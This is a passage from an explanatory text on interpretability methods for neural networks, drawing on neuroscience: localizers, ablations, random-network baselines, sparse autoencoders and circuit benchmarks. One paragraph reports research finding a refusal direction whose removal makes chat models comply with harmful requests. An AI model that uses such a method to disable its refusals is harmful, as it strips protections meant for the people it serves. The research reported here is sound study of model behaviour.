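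The results varied between models. Zeroing the arithmetic units of Phi-3.5-Mini lowered its score on a multiple-choice mathematics test from 40.3% to 32.1%, while zeroing random units had no such effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues found evidence of units specialized for mathematics in three of ten models and for beliefs in four of ten. But some models could hardly have shown an effect in mathematics. Falcon 7B scored 24.8% before any ablation, which is about chance on four-option questions. Qwen 2.5 7B is more informative because it started well above chance, at 58.5%. Zeroing its arithmetic units lowered its score to 56.4%, and zeroing random units lowered it to 55.9%.

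The contrasts are also less clean than the one between sentences and non-words. In the version for language models, hard problems used numbers from 100 to 200 and easy ones used numbers from 1 to 20, so the localizer would select a unit that only detects three-digit numbers. *An information theory account of cognitive control* raises a related problem for brain imaging, where a difference between two conditions may reflect the amount of information to process rather than the process being studied.

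The belief localizer has only twenty stories, and taking the top 1% of units always returns some, even if no unit distinguishes the two sets of stories. With 131,072 units, about 1,300 would pass a significance test at the 1% level by chance alone. Brain researchers know this problem from a scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show brain activity. The selected units therefore need to show the same difference on stories that were not used to select them.

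Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested these two localizers more thoroughly on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. For each localizer, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest activation, the 1% with the lowest, and 15 random selections. They then ran three tests of reasoning about beliefs and three of mathematics, two of which included images.

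Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. Zeroing a unit should matter little if its activation is already low, so these units were presumably more active on the test questions than on the simple sums used in the localizer.

Jamaa and colleagues also swapped the localizers. On all three tests of beliefs, the units selected with arithmetic caused a larger drop than those selected with belief stories. The opposite should have happened if the localizers had found separate systems. One explanation is that the arithmetic units include more outliers or other units that are important for many tasks. Another is that the tests of beliefs rely heavily on abilities that arithmetic also requires, such as keeping track of several items. In either case, a researcher who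 had tested the arithmetic units only on mathematics could have mistaken general damage for a specific effect.

### Better results for grammar and social reasoning

Localizers have worked better with narrower contrasts. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

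Repeating the selection on two separate halves of the pairs produced two sets that shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Random sets would share about 1%. A control that arbitrarily divided grammatical sentences into "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" ones produced an overlap of 1.03%, so the localizer was not just returning the same outlier units whatever the contrast.

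They then zeroed the units selected on one half of the pairs and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Setting the selected units to their average values also did more damage than doing the same to random units, which addresses much of the objection to zeroing. But the effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. Phenomena whose units were more consistent across the two halves did not show larger effects, so a unit's reliable response is not a good indicator of its importance.

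In grammatical agreement, the form of one word depends on another. The units for agreement between subject and verb overlapped with those for other kinds of agreement, such as "these books" or "the girl saw herself". Across the three kinds, this overlap averaged between 15% and 23%, compared with 6–8% for phenomena that don't involve agreement. The lower overlap with those phenomena is some evidence against the simpler explanation that the units respond to any mistake. The overlap among kinds of agreement is far from complete, so they share at most part of their processing.

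Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) returned to reasoning about beliefs in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using 1,400 stimuli and 20 models. Some of their contrasts are closely matched. In one, Nora offers Ben half of her 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money he will have. Because both questions follow the same story, a unit cannot be selected just for responding to words about people.

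A stricter way to select units when there are several control conditions is to calculate $t$ against each one and keep the lowest value. A unit with values of 6 and 0.5 gets 0.5, so it ranks below a unit with two values of 3. Pooling the controls might rank the first unit higher, although it hardly distinguishes the target from one of them. When this stricter method was tried, it did not clearly change the effects of ablation.

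Over all models and localizers, zeroing the belief units lowered performance on belief tasks more than zeroing control units did. The same was true of tasks about what speakers mean, such as understanding irony. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms. But on the scale of their statistical model, zeroing the belief units lowered performance on belief tasks by 0.25, only 0.06 more than zeroing the control units did, even though they had selected the controls for not responding to the contrast.

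Only three of the eight localizers showed the additional effect. For two of these, Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the models could keep track of objects, and performance on this test fell by a similar amount. The units may therefore support a more general ability that reasoning about beliefs depends on. Larger and better-matched sets of stories have improved on the earlier results, but they haven't yet isolated a system for theory of mind.

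### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

A localizer selects units that respond differently, whether or not the response affects the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead selected neurons by their estimated effect. They used pairs of inputs with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and a method called attribution patching:

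$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the neuron's activations on the original and altered inputs, and $m$ is the score of the original answer minus that of the altered one. The last term is the slope, or how much $m$ changes per unit of activation for small changes. If a neuron's activation goes from 2 to 5 and the slope is −0.4, putting the altered activation into the original run should lower $m$ by about 1.2. A neuron whose activation changes by 30 but whose slope is zero gets an estimated effect of zero, although a localizer would probably select it. The estimate treats the network as linear around the original input, so Han and colleagues checked it with real ablations.

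They applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which involve different networks in the human brain. For each task they took the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with those from the altered inputs, and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Neurons selected for | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
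|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

These results are much more specific than those from localizers. Without the neurons for a language task, the models made grammatical errors but could largely still reason. Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results, so zeroing doesn't always cause general damage. It may be less harmful here because the neurons are inside the feed-forward blocks rather than in the residual stream, which feeds into every later layer.

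The study also supports the division between language and reasoning more strongly than the circuits of Hanna and colleagues did. Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. But some tasks within a domain are nearly the same, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, and these pairs raise the within-domain average. Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary. Han and colleagues addressed this by testing GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is reasonable evidence that the divisions depend on more than vocabulary, although GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models.

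Together, the studies suggest that the weak results for arithmetic and beliefs are due more to the localizers than to a lack of specialization in the models. The comparison is inexact because Han and colleagues used larger models and different tasks.

### Contrasting instructions in representation engineering

A contrast can also produce a direction instead of a list of units. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in a 2023 paper of that name. They describe it as a top-down approach that locates and edits representations of concepts, unlike methods that start from small components.

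Zou and colleagues modelled their procedure on neuroimaging. Researchers first design a stimulus and a task. To study honesty, for example, they give the model the same statements twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to be dishonest. They then record the activations at chosen tokens and fit a simple linear model to them. A common version takes the difference between each pair of activation vectors and finds the direction $v$ along which these differences vary most. The product $v \cdot h$ then gives a score for any new activation vector $h$.

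For example, if the differences for three pairs are (2, 1), (4, 2) and (−2, −1), they all lie along the direction (2, 1) and differ only in length and sign. The calculation finds this direction, and the researcher uses the labels to decide which end means "honest". Unlike a localizer, the procedure doesn't require individual numbers in the residual stream to have a meaning.

The researcher can then add $v$ to the activations or remove it, and check whether the model becomes more or less honest. Much of the later work has focused on this kind of control, often using the even simpler method of subtracting one average from another. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests and found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025,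 Runjin Chen and colleagues used contrasting instructions to find directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as flattery. They used these vectors to monitor how a model's character changes during training and to limit unwanted changes.

Such control is useful even if the researcher has misunderstood the direction. But as evidence about processing steps, it has the same weakness as other subtractions, because harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in whether the model should refuse. A factorial set would also include harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and harmful requests in mild language. If the score tracks alarming words rather than harmfulness, the direction does not represent a decision to refuse.

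### Inferring a process from an active unit

A brain scan that shows a region becoming active when people process language doesn't show that people are processing language whenever the region is active. The second conclusion is a reverse inference. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* makes the same distinction, noting that subtraction only supports inferences from a mental process to a brain area. The strength of a reverse inference depends on how often the region is active without the process. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a process $M$ when a region is active ($A$):

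$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

In his 2006 paper *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*, the psychologist Russell Poldrack used a database of published imaging comparisons to calculate this for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech.

| | Broca's area active | Not active |
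|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8% of the others. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, activity in the area raises the probability of language from 50% to 69%, a modest gain for one of the best-known links between a region and a function. The result also depends on the starting probability. In the database, only 27% of all comparisons concerned language, compared with 45% of the 365 that activated the area.

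Researchers make the same inference when they name a unit after whatever activates it. Suppose a unit is active in 90% of stories about false beliefs and in 2% of other texts. It looks like an excellent detector. But if only one text in a thousand is such a story, the probability that an active unit indicates a false belief is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 4\%.$$

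About 96% of the texts that activate the unit are about something else. A researcher can measure this directly in a network by running the model on a large, varied collection of text and examining a random sample of the cases in which the unit is active. Looking only at the strongest activations can be misleading, because a unit may respond most strongly to one subject and more weakly to many others.

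A label that passes this check still only describes the inputs that activate the unit. A unit that is active only in stories about false beliefs might compute what a character believes, or it might respond to a typical pattern in the text, such as an object that moves while someone is away. To distinguish these, the researcher needs stories that contain the pattern without the false belief, such as ones where the character is away but watches the move through a window. If the unit computes the belief, changing its activation should change the model's answers about what the character believes but not about where the object is.

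### Limits of the scanner and limits of the reasoning

Many difficulties of brain imaging come from the equipment and don't arise in a network. Functional MRI combines the signals of the many neurons in each small block of tissue, and its readings vary even when the stimulus doesn't. Recordings from a network have neither problem, so the variation in a localizer's $t$ comes only from differences between the stimuli. A high $t$ means that the contrast should also appear with similar stimuli, but a set of twenty stories can still be unrepresentative, however precise the recordings are.

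Experimenters also have few ways to intervene in a human brain, and often depend on patients with accidental damage. Han and colleagues tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks in each of six models, which would be impossible with people. Researchers can change any activation in a model, but this can put the model in an unnatural state. They can reduce this problem by substituting average activations or activations from real inputs.

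The remaining problems come from the reasoning. A contrast selects whatever differs between two sets of stimuli, so a contrast meant to find units for difficulty can find units that respond to three-digit numbers, and one meant to find units for refusal can find units that respond to alarming words. Adding a step to a task may change the existing steps. A unit that responds during a process may not carry it out, and it may respond during many others. Perfect recordings solve none of these problems, but they make them easier to address. A researcher can run every combination of factors, measure how often a unit is active on unrelated text, and test the selected units on tasks that they should not affect.

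## Checking the methods on untrained networks and known machines

A method for finding processing steps can report a step that a network doesn't have, or miss one that it does have. Researchers don't know an ordinary network's steps, so they can count these mistakes only in systems where they know the answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned step that a method reports there is a false alarm. A machine that people designed has known steps, so researchers can check which ones a method misses.

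The share of a method's reports that are correct depends on both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. Suppose a method reports a certain step in 90 of 100 networks that contain it and in 30 of 100 that don't. If the two kinds of network are equally common, 90 of the 120 reports are correct, or 75%. If the method instead reported the step in 85 of the 100 networks without it, only 51% of its reports would be correct, even though its detection rate would still be 90%.

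### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported a well-known false alarm in brain imaging in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to follow the task.

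The cause was the number of tests. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If noise has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making any given voxel look active, it will produce about 130 false alarms per scan. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the chance for each voxel would have to be cut to 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004.

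Bennett told Live Science that he wanted to encourage the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected results to start correcting them. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize. Scientific American's blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about corrections.

### The same error in a network

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, reproduced the error with a BERT network that had random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's vectors over the words in each sentence. They then found the directions along which these averages varied most and checked whether position along each direction correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, as chance predicts, since testing 50 directions in each of 12 layers, for example, would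 give about 30 false alarms. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

A probe could also tell positive from negative reviews in the random network more often than guessing would. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this problem, because the information is really there. Random weights still turn "awful" and "great" into different vectors, and the probe can learn which vectors go with which opinion, even though the network hasn't learned any step for judging opinions. To find out whether training contributed anything, a researcher has to compare the probe's score with its scores on random networks, as well as with guessing.

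Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones with the same architecture, then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one more draw from the same group, which it would be if training had made no difference. It also prevents $p$ from being zero, which no finite number of comparisons could justify.

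The test compared BERT with 100 random networks. Probes for opinions in film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so a larger sample of sentences might reveal a statistically significant difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

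A third test used a Pythia model with 160 million weights to check whether activations for place names encode latitude and longitude. The random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. A linear probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the word vectors alone, and about 38% from the output of the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network this small advantage was about 25 standard deviations, because the random networks' scores barely differed from one another. The trained layers seem to improve the model's representation of location, but much of that representation was already in the word vectors.

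### How many random networks are enough?

With $B$ random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, which occurs when none of them does as well as the trained network. With 20 random networks, this minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, just low enough for a single test at the 5% level. With 100, it is about 0.0099.

A researcher who tests all twelve layers of BERT faces the salmon problem again. With a Bonferroni correction, a layer's p-value must be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks. With 100, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could have passed. The result for the middle layers therefore depends on a less strict standard. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common choice, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results instead of the chance of having any. It would accept three or more layers at 0.0099, because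 its threshold for the third-lowest of twelve p-values is 3 × 0.05/12, or 0.0125.

Another solution needs less computation. The researcher can put the layers on a common scale, take the best layer score from each random network, and compare every layer of the trained network with those best scores. Twenty random networks are then enough, because their best scores, like the trained network's, are each chosen from twelve layers.

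A low $p$ doesn't show that an effect is large. If no random network does as well as the trained one in 100 comparisons, $p$ is 0.0099 whether the lead is half a percentage point or thirty. The size of the lead is often more useful than $p$, and a researcher should report both.

### What to randomize

Random weights are only one of the possible baselines, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question |
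|---|---|
| Randomize all the weights | Does the result depend on training? |
| Randomize the layers but keep the word vectors | Do the trained layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| Randomize one block | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Shuffle the labels | Does the probe do better than on arbitrary labels? |
| Rotate the activation vectors at random | Are the individual numbers special? |
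| Use a partly trained version of the network | Did the result appear when the network learned the task? |

The baseline has to be able to change the result. A random rotation is useful for testing a claim about single neurons because it mixes them together, but it can't test a linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match and the score will stay the same.

Random networks can also differ from trained ones in irrelevant ways. For example, training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. To control for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) drew random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. In several respects, these networks resembled the trained model more closely than the same model before training did.

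### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders produce convincing features when a network has learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized versions of the same models.

To score each feature, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first read passages in which the feature was active and wrote an explanation, such as "names of rivers". It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and predicted from the explanation whether the feature was active on those tokens. The feature counts as interpretable if these predictions are accurate.

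In the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one, but in the smallest models they scored lower. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and scores fell almost to chance. The method therefore needs some regularity in the activations, but the regularity of the text is enough.

One possible reason is that random layers preserve the structure of their input. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few items from a large set, $x = Dz$, where each column of $D$ is the direction for one item and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of the same few items with new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. The nonlinear parts of a network complicate this argument, and experiments with small random networks suggested that these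 parts may make the activations sparser.

The features did differ in another respect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$. (With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit.) A feature that is active only on "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. High entropy isn't a sign of an abstract concept by itself, because the control with new vectors for every word had the highest entropy of all. A feature that combines high entropy with a good explanation is more convincing.

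Other researchers have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues, who found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not be rare, while many language concepts are. They also say that autoencoders may still capture things in trained networks that random networks lack.

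Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made the autoencoder partly random instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the direction each feature contributes. One version had a random encoder that training couldn't change, and another had a random decoder. In a third, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table compares such baselines with ordinary autoencoders.

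| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows them to turn by about 37 degrees. In Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given target, but turning it 37 degrees towards the target raises that to about 0.6. The third version could therefore have learned a lot. In the other two, half of the autoencoder could still adapt to the random half.

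These studies are strong evidence that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found what a network learned. They are less relevant to individual features that researchers have also tested by intervention. If changing a feature for Texas changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the evidence includes the feature's effect on the network's answer. A random network couldn't provide this evidence because it doesn't give the correct answer in the first place.

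### Selecting and testing on the same data

Choosing a result because it is large can also exaggerate it. Suppose a researcher runs the belief localizer, with its twenty stories, on Llama 3 8B, and every unit contains only noise. The 1% of units with the highest $t$ would average about 3 on these stories because the researcher picked the highest values. The same units would average zero on new stories, so reporting the first average as the strength of the effect would overstate it.

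This is called circular selection, and neuroscientists argued about it in the same year as the salmon scan. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Vul and colleagues on studies that reported implausibly high correlations between brain activity and behaviour. The correlations were that high because the analyses that selected the data were not independent of those that measured the effect.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the threshold stricter, but the units that pass will still tend to be those whose measured effects were raised by noise, so their effects will look larger than they are. Measuring the effects on stimuli that weren't used to select the units, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, avoids this bias.

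Random networks can reveal circular selection, but only if the researcher repeats the selection on each of them. In the example above, each random network would also produce units with an average $t$ of about 3, and the trained network would not stand out. If the researcher instead measured the random networks only at the positions selected in the trained one, the average $t$ there would be about zero, and noise in the trained network would look like a strong result.

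### What a comparison with random networks leaves open

Passing the test shows that training changed something the method can detect, but not that the network uses what the method found. It also doesn't show which of two processing models is correct. For example, probes might recover both x+y and y+z more accurately from a network trained to add x, y and z than from any random network, but this wouldn't show which two numbers the trained network adds first.

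Failing the test is just as easy to misread. A failure shows only that the probe's score gives no evidence of a learned step. A random network that makes a word's part of speech readable is in a sense doing something useful, because it passes on information from the word vectors, and the trained network may rely on the same information.

Some methods can't be checked by comparison with a random network, because a random network can't do the task and so an ablation can't make it noticeably worse. Heap and colleagues had this problem when they used a common measure of autoencoders, the drop in a language model's prediction quality when reconstructions replace its activations. The random models' predictions were very poor with or without the replacement. Interventions therefore need other controls, such as random directions in the trained network, or a processing model that there is no reason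 to expect the network to follow.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

The opposite check requires a machine whose steps researchers already know. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) describes a thought experiment in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

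Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran such a study on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. This made it possible to simulate the chip exactly, record every transistor and disable any of them. Engineers also have a full explanation of how the chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to control parts such as the registers, which store numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them.

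The processor's "behaviours" were the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing because the simulation was too slow. In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200 and only one game for 186. The transistors in the last group perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as the usual reasoning from lesions would.

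| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups with different roles, including transistors that store information | The groups don't explain how the chip processes an instruction |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong relation, much like neurons in visual areas | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
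| Correlating transistors with each other | Very weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | How the transistors work together |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in the brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Correct links from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results, and from the decoder to the status bits | In Pitfall, it missed the link from the accumulator back to the registers |
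| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing memory | What the chip does with the information it reads |

Many of these findings are true, and the last analysis even recovered signals that the chip uses. But none of them would help a reader work out that the chip runs in a cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. The results also closely resembled published results about brains, which makes it harder to dismiss the failure as specific to chips.

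Jonas and Kording point out that a brain is not a processor and that they tested a naive use of the methods. They say they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running a whole game. They also say they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

Both suggestions favour starting with a processing model and choosing stimuli to match. Suppose a researcher suspects that the chip adds the numbers in two registers. With 5 and 3 in the registers, the result is 8. Replacing the 5 with a 9 from another run, an interchange intervention, should give 12. The study included no analyses of this kind, so its results are good evidence against expecting steps to emerge from large recordings, but not against interchange interventions. The study doesn't show whether someone who didn't already know about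 registers would have thought of the right hypothesis.

### Networks with known algorithms

A very small network can expose a weakness in a method. Méloux and colleagues describe one that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A common test of a circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and both together all pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A and B are equally small. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1, while a circuit containing only B would still output 0. That rules out B alone. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both units passes both interventions. Because the designers know the whole network, they can see that the first test was too weak and know which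 interventions to use. Finding those interventions in a large network is difficult.

Two tools produce larger examples. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, is a compiler for transformers. A researcher writes a short program, for example to sort a list or count how often each token occurs, and Tracr calculates weights that make a transformer run the program. No training is involved, so the researcher knows which component performs each step and which directions hold each variable.

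InterpBench, published by Gupta and colleagues in 2024, is a collection of transformers whose weights come from training instead. Each network is trained to do the task and to give the answers that a chosen processing model predicts after interchange interventions. The training also penalizes components outside the intended circuit if they affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

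Scoring a method is simple when the circuit is known. Suppose the circuit has 20 of a network's 1,000 connections, and a search returns 25 connections, of which 15 are correct. The search has found 75% of the circuit, and 60% of the connections it returned are correct. A search that returned all 1,000 connections would find 100% of the circuit, but only 2% of them would be correct, so researchers need both numbers. They can't calculate either number for an ordinary network, because they don't know its true circuit, and a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour may still be the wrong one.

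The main objection to these networks is that they are simpler than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions, whereas trained networks often seem to use the same directions for many features. A compiled network also has no leftover information from other tasks and no second way to compute the same answer, unless the programmer writes one. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on a language model. InterpBench partly avoids this problem, but it uses interchange interventions to put the algorithm into each network, which probably gives an advantage to methods that use the same interventions to find it.

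The objection limits what a success can show, but a failure is still informative. If a method can't recover a sorting program from a network that contains little else, there is no good reason to trust it on a language model, unless the method depends on some property that only trained networks have.

### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind on sparse autoencoders, using artificial activations instead of a network. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They set the autoencoders' number of features, and the number active at a time, to the true values, which nobody knows for a real network. They counted a feature as recovered if one of the autoencoder's directions was close enough to it.

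In one version of the test, all the features were equally common. In the other, a few were common and most were rare, as they seem to be in language models. The table compares TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of features for every vector, with the three other designs in the study.

| Features | Design | Variation reconstructed | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | TopK | not compared here | 99.9% |
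| Equally common | Three others | about 67% | almost none |
| Mostly rare | TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| Mostly rare | Three others | about 71% | 7–9% |

A good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. In the second version, all four designs reconstructed the vectors about equally well, but one recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. In the first version, one of the three weaker designs reconstructed about two thirds of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

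The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features, so the low percentages for rare features are less serious than they look. The frequencies in the test ranged from about 6 in 100 vectors to 3 in a million. Given how they were distributed, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK therefore missed mainly features that hardly ever occur. That may be acceptable for a researcher who wants to describe typical processing, but it is a serious gap for one looking for a step that a network uses only in rare situations.
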